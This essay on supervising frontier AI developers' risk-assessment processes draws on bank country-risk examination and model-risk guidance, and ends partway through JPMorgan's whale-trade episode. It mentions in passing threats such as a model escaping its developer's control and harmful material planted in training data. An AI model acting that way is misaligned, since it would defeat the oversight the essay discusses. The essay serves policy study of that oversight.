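# Supervising how AI developers assess risk instead of checking outcomes model by model

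## What it means to supervise a risk-assessment process

In a process review, a supervisor examines how a firm identifies, measures and acts on risk. In AI policy, the firms are the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main alternative is a model-by-model check, in which a regulator tests each model, or orders a test, and decides whether the model is safe enough. Bank supervisors have for decades reviewed how banks manage the risks of lending abroad and the quantitative methods they use to estimate losses, and several proposals for AI draw on this practice.

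A hypothetical case shows how much the two approaches can differ. A developer has finished training a model and wants to release it next month. Officials worry that the model could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous pathogen.

Suppose the regulator runs its own tests on a model. Its staff get access for two weeks, give the model 200 biology questions and a few long planning tasks, and compare the score with a limit they set in advance. The score is under the limit, so the release goes ahead. The regulator has learned something about this model without having to trust the developer, but it has learned nothing about abilities it did not test for. When the developer finishes a successor four months later, the staff have to start over.

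Suppose a developer tested a model and concluded that the risk was low. An examiner (the person who carries out a process review, whether a public official or an outside assessor) asks to see how the developer reached that conclusion. The file shows that the testers had the model for three days. They never tried a version without its trained-in refusals, so they may have measured the refusals rather than what the model knew. Someone raised the threshold for "low risk" a month before the tests, and the staff biologist who objected had nobody to take the objection to. None of this proves that the model is dangerous, but it suggests that the developer would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model, and would do so again with the next one. The examiner records each deficiency as a finding, which the developer then has to correct.

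A developer with an orderly, well-staffed process can still reach a false conclusion about risk, and an examiner who looks only at the process may accept that conclusion.

### What a developer's risk assessment contains

Frontier developers generally publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will assess severe risks and what they will do at given levels of risk. A risk assessment applies that framework to a particular model. It starts with a list of threats, such as the model helping with biological weapons, automating hacking, or escaping its developer's control. For each threat, the developer's staff or outside evaluators test the model with question sets or long tasks in a simulated environment. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get the model to perform as well as it can.

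The developer then compares the results with thresholds, which describe abilities serious enough to call for stronger protection. If the model reaches or might reach a threshold, the developer has to show that it has adequate safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, monitoring of accounts and security against theft of the model. Finally, someone with authority decides whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. Some developers set out their reasoning as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

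Outsiders see little of the evidence behind a developer's safety case. Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that officials should have access to any evidence that the company's safety team relies on or ought to rely on, in proportion to how much of the safety case rests on it. This includes the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, logs of their outputs with customers' identities removed, versions of the model that don't refuse requests and, as methods for reading a model's internal workings improve, full access to those workings. Training data would matter in some cases, for instance to check whether someone had planted harmful material in it, but training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive, probably would not. It is important to include evidence that the team ought to rely on, because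 an examiner who sees only what the developer chose to gather will have trouble noticing that a test was never run.

### Prescribing the means, the result or the planning

The academic groundwork for this kind of supervision comes from work unrelated to AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government intervenes. A firm plans, acts and then produces outputs, which include harms to other people as well as goods for sale. Technology-based regulation tells firms what equipment to install or what steps to follow. Performance-based regulation prescribes the result and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan: to identify hazards, choose measures against them, monitor whether the measures work, train its staff and revise the plan. Process review is how a regulator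 checks that the firm has done this properly.

A law requiring AI developers to use a particular training technique would prescribe the means. A law capping a model's score on a test of pathogen knowledge would prescribe a result. A law requiring developers to write a risk assessment and act on it would prescribe planning.

Meat inspection went through this change. For most of the twentieth century, US inspectors looked at and smelled carcasses, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant has to list the hazards at every stage of processing and identify the points where it can remove or reduce them. It sets its own limit for each point and writes down how often it will check the limit and what it will do after a breach. Officials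 do not approve the plan in advance, but they can read it and all the records. They can still take their own samples, and they can act against a plant whose plan is inadequate or whose food is contaminated.

Other planning laws are far weaker. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write plans for using less of them and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan. Firms do not have to carry out the plans, and the public cannot read them. Under US rules on chemical accidents, by contrast, firms must certify their operating procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. "Management-based" rules therefore vary widely in strictness, and a developer's duty to have a safety framework could fall anywhere in that range.

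### Whether frontier AI fits

Coglianese and Lazer's case for prescribing planning starts from costs. Firms usually know better than governments how to reduce the harm they do, but they have little reason to spend money on it or to share what they know. If the firms in a sector are alike and their technology is stable, the government can study the problem once and prescribe the means. If it can cheaply measure the harm, or something that tracks the harm closely, it can prescribe the result. Management-based regulation has its strongest justification where neither holds, because the firms differ widely and the results are hard to measure. (They allow that it may sometimes be worth using elsewhere.)

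Frontier AI meets the condition about variety, mostly because its methods change over time. At any given moment the developers are rather similar. Bennett counts only three to six US companies at the frontier, and all of them train large neural networks in broadly the same way. But their methods change so quickly that a rule about means written for this year's models may have little effect on next year's. Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as variety, so this rapid change is enough to meet their condition. The case for process review would therefore weaken if the technology settled down.

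It is harder to judge whether frontier AI meets the condition about measurement. Regulators want to prevent rare, severe harms and cannot wait for them to happen in order to count them, so they need a proxy. Bennett points out that the nuclear industry has core damage frequency (how often a reactor's core can be expected to suffer damage) and banks have value at risk (an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose), but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Individual abilities are easier to measure. For example, a regulator can test whether a model is able to break into a test network, although the resulting harm also depends on the safeguards, who has access and what attackers do with the model. Frontier AI thus meets the condition for overall risk but meets it less clearly for particular dangerous abilities. Where a good test exists, Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning favours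 using it.

If nobody can measure how safe a model is, an examiner will also struggle to tell a good risk assessment from one that only looks thorough. A meat inspector who doubts a plan, by contrast, can swab the meat. Coglianese and Lazer admit to some ambiguity about what counts as good management even in the industries they studied, and they warn that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator designs the system well. For an AI developer, the costly part of the plan is the promise to delay a release. But Bennett argues that the lack of a safety measure strengthens the case for flexible oversight over fixed rules. It seems to make process review both more necessary and less reliable.

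### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese, a law professor, later applied the idea to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum. Their paper, *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), objects to the guardrail, the metaphor politicians use most often. A guardrail is a fixed barrier beside a known road, and it works with nobody watching. They argue that fixed barriers don't suit AI because it has so many uses and they keep changing. Regulators write a standard by generalising over a stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes, and AI is not such a class. Coglianese and Crum's example of a guardrail that fails is a ban on the use of racial variables, since a model can still learn to discriminate from a correlated variable such as a zip code. They would still have an AI-assisted braking system pass the same test as any other brakes, but general-purpose models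 are harder to test this way because people use them for so many things.

A leash, in their sense, is a duty to manage risk under human oversight. The firm would document what its systems are for and how they might fail or do harm, then follow a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. It might also have to attack its own model during training to find weaknesses. Regulators could read the documents and the training information, and outside auditors could review the plans. The requirements can be stricter for a firm whose systems have caused trouble before, with more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or even the regulator's approval of the management plan.

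One of Coglianese and Crum's cases shows the kind of error a process review might catch. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a road at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never settled on what she was. They suggest, in hindsight and with a "perhaps", that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. The example still fits process review, because the reviewer could have found the gap by reading the test plan, without testing the car.

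They also want at least some guardrails alongside leashes. Where a risk is specific and the right response is clear, a rule can prescribe that response. For instance, if a user asks a chatbot for instructions on self-harm, the law could require the chatbot to give information about a crisis line.

The article's argument applies only partly to frontier developers. Much of it rests on differences among AI products, from film recommendations to cancer screening to pizza-delivery robots, and those differences matter less to a law that covers half a dozen companies. The argument still applies in that a single general-purpose model has many uses and the technology changes quickly. The evidence that management-based rules work comes from outside AI. Coglianese and Crum cite one study that found less toxic air pollution in states with pollution-planning laws and another that found less foodborne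 illness after food-safety planning became mandatory. Researchers could count emissions and illnesses in those cases, but nobody can run the same study on a catastrophe that has not happened. The findings therefore support the general method but provide little evidence about whether it would work on the risks that worry people most about frontier AI. Coglianese and Crum also warn that, without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions".

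### Supervision

A duty to plan does not specify who checks the planning or what powers they have. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues for supervision, which he defines by two elements: officials can obtain non-public information from a firm without opening a formal investigation, and they have discretion over what to do with it. His model is bank supervisors, who can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level, look at new products before they go on sale, and require changes when something worries them. Their responses range from informal advice to enforcement. The two elements depend on each other. As Bennett observes, officials who may ask for anything have to choose what to ask for, and learning of a danger is of little use if they can do nothing about it.

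For AI, Wills would have the legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would regularly report on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also see models that a developer uses internally and has not released. Bennett expects the gravest risks to arise before release, when a company uses its best models for its own AI research, so testing models only at release would be too late to address those risks.

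The argument for supervision rests on uncertainty. Wills thinks rigid rules for AI would soon be out of date, and he describes many of the worst risks as speculative for now. Supervision would let a government watch and build expertise while it holds off on stronger action.

Supervision is a standing relationship between officials and a firm. Process review, which is easily confused with it, is one thing the officials can do within that relationship. According to Bennett, examiners at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, usually look first at whether a bank has strong processes for finding and managing its risks, and leave the responsibility for those risks with the bank. They examine the bank's own data when a question is especially important or when they suspect that the bank's account is inadequate or misleading. A supervisor of an AI developer could similarly audit its risk management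 and then, for example, try to repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result. Supervision can therefore include testing models, and a private auditor with no power to give orders can carry out a process review. In the invented case, the examiner who read that file would have good reason to ask for a proper test of the model before its release.

Others have made related proposals. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This suits process review, since a process belongs to a company. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government examine developers and that accredited private verifiers check whether developers follow their own frameworks. In a Knowledge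 at Wharton podcast the same month, *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026), the Wharton professor Peter Conti-Brown argued for bank-style supervision and stress tests of AI companies.

Wills concedes that wide discretion is in tension with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. Supervisors may also defer too much to the companies they watch, especially when those companies can pay them far more than the government does, or they may be too zealous and block useful products. Firms may not know how to comply. The regulator may gradually expand its remit and lose focus on the most serious risks, and its files would attract hackers. Wills judges that none of these objections is reason enough to reject the idea, provided the agency has real technical expertise, a clear scope and good information security. All three are difficult to achieve, and getting the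 expertise means hiring from the same small pool of people as the developers.

Supervisors of AI developers would face the same problem as bank supervisors unless a legislature said how much risk it was prepared to accept. The former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo (2026) notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should aim to make banks. Perfect safety would choke off lending, so supervisors have had to aim for something less and use their own judgement about which practices to stop. Because their purpose is so general, Tarullo adds, people can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on supervision.

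Wills's full-length article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a stricter test than his summary suggests. He argues that governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the most open to challenge, because anyone who thinks a regulator could approve models one by one, as regulators do with medicines, will deny that it is met. If they are right, Wills's test counts against supervision.

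### Broad principles first, specific rules later

Discretion on this scale may be suitable only for a while. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compared broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol. Developers know what a rule requires, and regulators can enforce it cheaply, but it goes out of date and encourages box-ticking. A principle adapts better but costs more to enforce. This distinction differs from Coglianese and Lazer's, since a duty to plan can be written as a one-sentence principle in a statute or as forty pages of detailed regulations. Schuett and colleagues advised governments to begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor compliance, and urgently build up regulators' abilities. They thought the regime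 should probably move towards rules as knowledge improved.

The paper is now dated. Schuett and colleagues wrote it in 2024, soon after the EU had passed its AI Act and while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force. President Trump has since rescinded the order, and lawmakers have moved on to other measures. The paper's most durable part is a list of seven assumptions, because readers can use it to judge when the advice no longer applies. Schuett and colleagues assumed that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices were immature, and that developers were best placed to improve them. They also assumed that developers' incentives did not match the public interest, that regulators lacked expertise and information, and that developers could tolerate regulatory uncertainty. They wrote that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer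 more rules from the start.

Process review depends most on the remaining assumption, that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules themselves. This is not obvious, since the same list describes regulators as short of expertise. It implies that someone who could not have designed a risk assessment can still recognise a bad one. US bank examiners made a similar assumption when they began to review how banks judged the risks of lending to foreign countries.

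## How bank examiners came to review country-risk analysis

In the 1970s, the same foreign loan could look sound or doubtful depending on which US agency examined the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examined nationally chartered banks, the Federal Reserve examined the state-chartered banks that had joined it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examined the other state-chartered banks it insured. The three agencies had no common method for judging country risk, the risk that economic, social or political events in a foreign country will harm a bank's financial interests. In *Federal Supervision of the International Operations of Banks* (1977), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the OCC and the Federal Reserve to agree on a single approach.

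The three agencies' system took effect in the spring of 1979. A new body, the Interagency Country Exposure Review Committee (ICERC), rated the countries. Examiners pointed out each bank's heavy lending to risky countries and reviewed the bank's own system for managing country risk. All of this was advisory. The agencies wanted banks to spread their loans across countries, but they never defined how much spreading was enough. Over the next thirty years, they dropped most of the ratings but continued to review how banks managed country risk.

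### How the committee rated countries

ICERC's nine members, one headquarters official and two senior examiners from each of three agencies, met three times a year. They started from a "screen", a ranking of 75 countries that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York prepared from five indicators. Two indicators compared a country's current account balance (roughly, what it earns abroad minus what it spends there) with its exports, one over a single year and the other over three. Two more compared its net interest payments, one with its exports and the other with its foreign reserves. The fifth was the share of export earnings spent on servicing debt. A country in the riskiest quarter on at least two indicators went into the first group, and one in the riskier half on at least two went into the second. The data were one to two years old, and the ranking did not estimate how likely a country was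 to stop paying.

Members then adjusted the ranking by judgement, using country studies, economists' briefings and what examiners had heard from the large international banks. They called a country "classified" if it had stopped servicing its debts or was about to. They rated the others "weak", "moderately strong" or "strong".

To use these ratings, an examiner compared a bank's loans to each country with the bank's capital, which absorbs its losses. If the loans came to more than 10 percent of capital for a weak country, or 15 percent for a moderately strong one, the examiner had to write a "special comment" in the examination report, with a standard paragraph about the country and another on the make-up of the bank's loans there. Just below those levels, the decision to comment depended on how much of the money was due in more than a year. The agencies had chosen the levels by judgement,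 not by calculating the chance that a bank would fail, though the 10 percent figure resembles an old limit on lending to any one borrower.

In the process review, examiners checked whether the bank analysed economic, social and political developments in the countries it lent to, whether it set a dollar limit for each country, and whether it monitored and controlled its lending against those limits. They read the bank's lending policies, country analyses and reports to the board, talked to senior managers and filled in a 15-item questionnaire. The items included whether lending officers periodically visited the countries and whether the bank had a clear procedure for exceeding a limit.

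### GAO's audit of 1982

GAO's *Bank Examination For Country Risk And International Lending* (1982) covered 102 banks, about half of those examined under the new system. GAO's auditors read examination reports and examiners' workpapers from 1978 to 1981.

GAO first examined the committee's ratings from October 1980, which had put seven countries in the classified group and 16 in the weak group. Of the ten countries that fell behind on payments or came close to it over the following year, six had been classified and three rated weak. GAO concluded that the committee had done a good job of identifying countries in arrears. This took little foresight for the classified countries, which got that label because they were already in trouble. The warnings about other countries looked much less accurate. Thirteen of the 16 weak countries kept paying, as did all 19 moderately strong ones. GAO worried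 that if banks began to heed such warnings, sound countries would lose credit they needed. It suggested limiting special comments to weak countries.

The agencies refused because a bank with large loans to a country needs a long time to reduce them in an orderly way, so it must hear about trouble early. Later figures support their decision. In GAO testimony to Congress, *Federal Supervision of Overseas Lending by U.S. Banks*, Mendelowitz (1989) reported how often countries with each rating later had trouble servicing their debts.

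| Trouble within | Countries rated strong | Countries rated moderately strong | Countries rated weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 2.9% | 21.8% |
| 2 years | 3.6% | 9.5% | 39.2% |
| 3 years | 8.9% | 16.5% | 53.4% |

Most countries rated "weak" did not get into trouble within a year, but more than half did within three years. The figures cover ratings from 1979 to the mid-1980s, when many countries got into difficulty together, so the rates would probably have been lower in a calmer period. Still, countries with worse ratings did have trouble more often. The committee could also have given sharper warnings. Using only information that was public at the time, GAO's staff picked out a subgroup of the "weak" countries in which 72 percent had trouble within a year.

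The warnings seem to have had little effect on the banks. GAO looked at six countries on which at least ten banks had received special comments in 1979. For each country, 70 to 83 percent of those banks received another in 1980. For the country with the most comments, 49 of 59 banks were still above the level for special comment a year later.

A bank might have slowed its lending without getting below the threshold, so GAO also fitted a statistical model to the changes in lending:

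change in loans as a share of capital = A + b1 × (share at the start of the year) + b2 × (which year it was) + b3 × (whether the bank had a comment the year before) + error

If examiners' comments restrained lending, b3, the coefficient on comments, should be negative. GAO estimated the equation for eight countries and five groupings of banks by size. Eleven of the 40 resulting equations fitted reasonably well, and b3 was negative and statistically significant in only one of them. Most of these equations rested on fewer than 30 observations, so they could have missed a moderate effect. GAO called its conclusion tentative, and the Federal Reserve called it premature.

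Bankers may not have known what the agencies wanted from them. Members of the committee told GAO that the comments were meant to make banks slow or stop the growth of the loans in question, but the agencies said in their formal replies that they only wanted banks to lend with full knowledge of the risks. Examiners also used the first page of a report inconsistently, although it is the part that a bank's management reads most closely. One bank had lent 105 percent of its capital to a single risky country, and the examiner left this off the first page.

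The process review had a different weakness. GAO often could not tell whether examiners had done it. The table shows what GAO found in each agency's files.

| | OCC | Federal Reserve | FDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks where examiners addressed all three questions | 78% | 92% | 49% |
| Banks where workpapers supported a review of all three | 63% | 67% | 15% |
| Files containing the questionnaire | 20 of 40 | 10 of 21 | 1 of 27 |
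| Files containing the bank's written policy | 25 of 40 | 15 of 21 | 9 of 27 |

The FDIC said it did not generally require examiners to document a system they had found adequate. Missing documentation could therefore mean either that examiners had found the system adequate or that they had not reviewed it. GAO replied that examiners should document good systems as well as bad ones, to show that the review had taken place and to help later examiners.

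The same gaps kept GAO from measuring whether the reviews led to improvements. Examiners had recorded 52 recommendations or criticisms of banks' systems, and the files showed that banks had accepted eight of them at least in part. For another 34, GAO had no later examination report to check. Some examiners also noted only the problems that remained, so a bank's fixes might go unrecorded.

### Adequate systems and a debt crisis

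GAO still tried to assess the banks' systems. Of the 28 banks with at least $1 billion in foreign loans, it judged that 75 percent had adequate systems and one had an inadequate system. It could not tell for the other 21 percent. It also could not judge the systems of 61 percent of the smaller lenders, because the files contained too little information.

GAO published these figures on 2 September 1982, just after the developing-country debt crisis began in August. According to Mendelowitz, developing countries owed US banks $139.7 billion just before the crisis, or 211 percent of the banks' regulatory capital. For the nine largest banks the figure was 323 percent. Most of the big lenders had therefore passed a review of how they managed country risk when the industry's loans to developing countries were about twice the losses its capital could absorb.

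The 75 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. GAO relied on the examiners' files and did not examine the banks itself. It counted a system as adequate if the files contained evidence of all three elements and no outstanding criticism, and it warned that an assessment of its own might have come out differently. The figure therefore measures whether banks had analysts, limits and monitoring, not whether the analysis was right or the limits were low enough.

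The three questions and the comment levels also applied to only one country at a time. A bank could have made short-term loans worth 9 percent of its capital to each of the 16 weak countries and 14 percent to each of the 19 moderately strong ones. It would have had more than four times its capital at risk, and examiners would not have had to comment on any of it, although the loans would have appeared in a list of concentrations. The bank would have looked well diversified until many of the countries got into trouble in the same few years.

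Banks also received direct official judgments, because examiners passed on the committee's ratings. The ratings were fairly good, but GAO found little sign that banks lent less as a result, so this history does not show that direct judgments would have worked where reviewing processes failed. The audit also cannot show whether banks with better systems came through the crisis in better shape, because GAO judged only one large lender's system inadequate, which left no group to compare the others with.

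### The 1983 law and the dispute over reserves

Congress responded with the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. One section, now in the U.S. Code as *Strengthened supervision of international lending*, requires the agencies to evaluate banks' foreign exposure and consider it when judging whether a bank has enough capital. The act also required banks, in some circumstances, to respond to the ratings by setting aside a reserve against "transfer risk". This is the risk that a borrower cannot get the foreign currency it needs to repay because its country has run short or restricts access to it.

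The committee split its bottom category into four groups. Countries that had fallen behind on payments but were taking steps to recover generally went into the highest, "other transfer risk problems". The lower groups were "substandard", "value-impaired" and "loss". The agencies required reserves only for the last two.

GAO thought this far too lenient and subtitled its 1988 report *International Banking* "Supervision of Overseas Lending Is Inadequate". The agencies had required $2.3 billion in reserves, but only against value-impaired loans, which GAO found made up less than 2 percent of all loans to developing countries. It recommended requiring reserves for loans to every country with debt trouble and basing them mainly on the loans' market prices. A year later Mendelowitz put the required reserves at $4.9 billion and estimated that, based on market prices, at least $49 billion was needed.

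The regulators replied that market prices were no substitute for the judgement of experienced examiners and that the proposal would needlessly limit their flexibility. Mendelowitz said the regulators' main aim when the crisis began was to keep the banking system from crashing. Reserves on the scale that GAO wanted would have cut deeply into the capital of the largest banks, so the regulators had a reason to go slowly regardless of their ratings. The banks did add more than $20 billion to their general reserves, much of it not formally earmarked for these loans.

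The gap between the two reserve figures came from a disagreement between the agencies and GAO about what to require of banks, not about which countries were risky. GAO found that ICERC's ranking of countries was very close to those of major international banks and to one based on market prices. An AI regulator that soundly assessed a developer's risks could likewise face pressure not to act if acting would seriously harm the company.

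GAO also went back to the examiners' files, this time for 56 banks that held 88 percent of reported foreign loans. In papers from December 1983 to May 1986, it did not find documentation that examiners had adequately reviewed the banks' systems for managing country risk or checked the accuracy of their foreign-loan reports. These examinations came after both the crisis and the new law, so neither had fixed the problem GAO identified in 1982.

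### From three questions to six

In late 1997 the agencies decided to find out how banks were managing country risk. Examiners gathered the information during ordinary examinations, and the Interagency Country Exposure Review Committee published the results in *Common Practices for Country Risk Management in U.S. Banks* (1998). By then nearly all the banks in the sample would have done well on the three questions of 1979. Every bank had a formal programme, limits on lending by country and some system of monitoring, and all but one small bank assigned ratings to countries.

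The quality of the ratings was another matter, because few banks had a good way to check them. At some of the multinational banks, the department that reviewed loans made sure that staff had applied the right country rating to each loan, but it did not assess the rating itself because it lacked the expertise. Internal auditors at others confirmed that staff had followed the procedure for producing ratings. Small banks generally had nobody in audit or loan review who could judge a country rating at all. (On regional banks the study is inconsistent: its summary reports no independent validation at most of them, while the text below reports that a committee or review department generally provided it.)

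Many banks therefore relied on outside opinions, including those of the government's Interagency Country Exposure Review Committee (ICERC). ICERC's rating of a country as strong, moderately strong or weak helped the multinational banks judge whether their own rating was reasonable. Two small banks deferred to ICERC. The banks trusted the commercial rating agencies less, and some bank credit managers thought the agencies rated emerging markets half a grade to a full grade too high.

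Most banks still had no formal limit on their lending to a whole region. Several were revising their estimates of possible trading losses in emerging markets, because recent events in Southeast Asia had shown that the banks had overestimated how easily they could sell or hedge their positions.

The agencies turned these lessons into guidance in February 2002, with a joint statement that, as the OCC (2002) told banks, built on the 1998 study. The text, published as the Federal Reserve's *Country Risk*, gives examiners six questions to ask about a bank's analysis, which a later section adapts to AI developers:

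1. Does the bank assess the risk of every country where it does business or plans to, using both figures and judgement?
2. Does it carry out a formal analysis at least once a year, and follow events in between?
3. Does the analysis cover every kind of country risk, including any peculiar to the customers the bank is pursuing?
4. Does the bank document the analysis properly, and do the people who decide how much to lend get conclusions they can act on?
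5. Does it put enough resources into the analysis for the size and sophistication of its foreign business?
6. Are its conclusions about a country reasonable in light of other sources, such as outside research, rating services and ICERC?

The first five questions are about how the bank does its work. The last, which the agencies describe as a final check of the process, is about the bank's conclusion. Examiners can use it to catch a bank that follows every step but still badly misjudges a country's risk. To ask it, they need only other estimates to compare with the bank's, not a complete analysis of their own.

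A bank whose rating differed from ICERC's was not necessarily wrong. ICERC rated only transfer risk, while a bank was supposed to look ahead and consider everything that could go wrong in a country, including war, expropriation and a collapsing currency. An examiner would have to find out why the ratings differed. Agreement between ratings can also mislead. In the 1980s ICERC, the major banks and the market ranked countries in much the same way, so comparing their ratings would not have revealed anything they had all overlooked.

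Other parts of the statement deal with the weakness that the debt crisis exposed. The agencies told banks to consider limiting, or at least monitoring, their lending to whole regions, since one country's trouble often spreads to its neighbours. They also said that banks should periodically estimate how different bad scenarios would affect their foreign loans and report the results to the board, and that the staff who market and make loans should be separate from those who rate countries and set the limits.

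### Ratings only after a default

Until 2008 ICERC rated every country to which US banks together had lent $1 billion or more, along with some smaller borrowers that mattered a great deal to at least five banks. In November 2008 the agencies decided that ICERC would rate only countries in default. They abolished the ratings "strong", "moderately strong", "weak" and "other transfer risk problems", and the committee switched to one regular meeting a year. Banks would assess the risk of lending to all other countries themselves, and examiners would keep reviewing how they did so.

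The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC gave several reasons for the change in their *Guide to the Interagency Country Exposure Review Committee Process* (2008). They said banks had improved their analysis, monitoring and limits since the 1983 act, "notwithstanding the 2007-08 credit crisis", that governments were publishing clearer accounts, and that the change would significantly reduce the burden on banks while still meeting the act's requirements. In a shorter notice, *Changes to the Interagency Country Exposure Review Committee Process* (2008), they added that commercial information on country risk was now widely available. The notice contains no figures on how accurate the banks' own ratings had become.

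The change weakened the sixth question. ICERC had been one of the outside sources that examiners could compare with a bank's conclusions, and the agencies abolished the ratings that multinational banks had said they found useful. After 2008 an examiner could compare a bank's rating with ICERC's only once a country had defaulted, which is too late to test the bank's foresight. For every other country, examiners had to rely on commercial and academic sources. Those may be good enough for country risk, where rating agencies, bond prices and published research are plentiful, but an AI regulator that gave up its own testing would have far fewer independent estimates to use.

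The banks' analysis was soon tested when Greece restructured its debts in 2012 and Cyprus temporarily shut its banks in 2013. In *Country Risk Management* (2016), a handbook for examiners, the OCC drew the lesson that country risk is not confined to emerging markets and that banks should analyse every country they operate in, including developed ones. In 1998, one multinational bank had given no rating to France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and others had set no limits for countries they considered very safe. The OCC does not report how banks had rated Greece or Cyprus before the crises, or whether the old committee would have done better, so the handbook shows that the agency found something to correct after the change, but not that the change was to blame.

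The handbook also shows how much the review has grown since 1979. Examiners reach two separate conclusions, one on the quantity of country risk a bank carries (low, moderate or high) and one on the quality of its risk management (strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak). A bank with excellent procedures can still be rated "high" for the quantity of risk it carries. GAO's 75 percent figure did not separate quantity from quality. Examiners look at what prompts the bank to change a rating and whether it does so in time, whether the people who assign ratings have a stake in the lending, and whether the ratings are reasonable given other sources. They can bring in the agency's economists, or a colleague who leads country-risk reviews at another bank and can compare the two banks. If ICERC has rated a country, the bank's own rating cannot be better than ICERC's.

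This arrangement is still in place. In July 2026 the OCC listed the 2002 statement, the 2008 change and the 2016 handbook together as its material on country risk. It had edited the handbook in March 2025, but only to remove references to risks to a bank's reputation. Examiners who use the handbook also check whether someone independent has validated the models a bank uses to rate countries. The agencies have separate guidance on validating models.

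## How bank examiners review the models banks rely on

A bank with ten million credit-card applicants cannot have an expert judge each one, so it uses a model, a formula that turns an applicant's income, debts and payment record into an estimate, such as a 3 percent chance of default within a year. Banks also use models to value securities, detect fraud and decide how much capital they need. An error in a model affects every decision based on it, and managers can easily miss the error because the output looks precise. Supervisors call the danger of being misled by a model "model risk."

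In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC published guidance on managing model risk, usually called SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under both versions, the bank checks its own models, and examiners review how well it does so.

### The procedure

The bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. It ranks them by materiality, which depends on how much of its business relies on the output and what the output is used for. A model that helps set the bank's capital requires closer attention than one that forecasts visits to branches. For the least important models, the bank may do little more than list them and watch for signs that they have become more important.

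The bank then validates the important models, usually before first use. Reviewers check each model's conceptual soundness, or whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. They might object that the data behind the credit-card formula all came from years of low unemployment. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's estimates with what happened. If the formula gave a group of borrowers a 3 percent chance of default and 6 percent of them defaulted, it needs revision. The bank monitors a model for as long as it is in use, because a formula that worked for salaried employees may fail when the bank starts lending to students.

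Internal auditors check whether the reviewers' work is rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, generally without repeating the work themselves. The agencies also advise banks to look at their models together, since several may depend on the same data or assumption and go wrong at the same time. The three country-risk questions of 1979 included nothing like this.

### Effective challenge

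All of these checks depend on someone being able to say that an estimate is wrong and get it changed. The agencies call this "effective challenge", which SR 26-2 defines as critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

A reviewer needs expertise, independence and influence, and each is of little use without the other two. Many of the auditors and loan reviewers in the 1998 study of country risk were independent but lacked the expertise to judge a rating. The person who built a bank model has the expertise, but has spent months on it and may not want to find a flaw. A reviewer with both expertise and independence still needs influence, because the head of trading may otherwise ignore the findings.

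The wording has changed a little since 2011, when the Federal Reserve said that effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. "Incentives" covers more than "independence". A reviewer in a separate department may still be afraid to hold up a profitable business, and an organisation chart would not show that fear. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. That is sensible, but rigour is harder for examiners to check than a reporting line.

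### JPMorgan's new risk model

Nine months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty model just as one of its trading portfolios was growing dangerously. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and a January 2013 report by the bank's own Management Task Force both describe the episode in detail.

The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies keep paying their debts. The portfolio grew from $51 billion in net face value at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. The bank measured the risk of loss by value at risk, here the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5 percent of trading days. In January 2012 the CIO's trading pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk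 limit of $125 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million after hearing that a new bank model would soon lower the CIO's figure.

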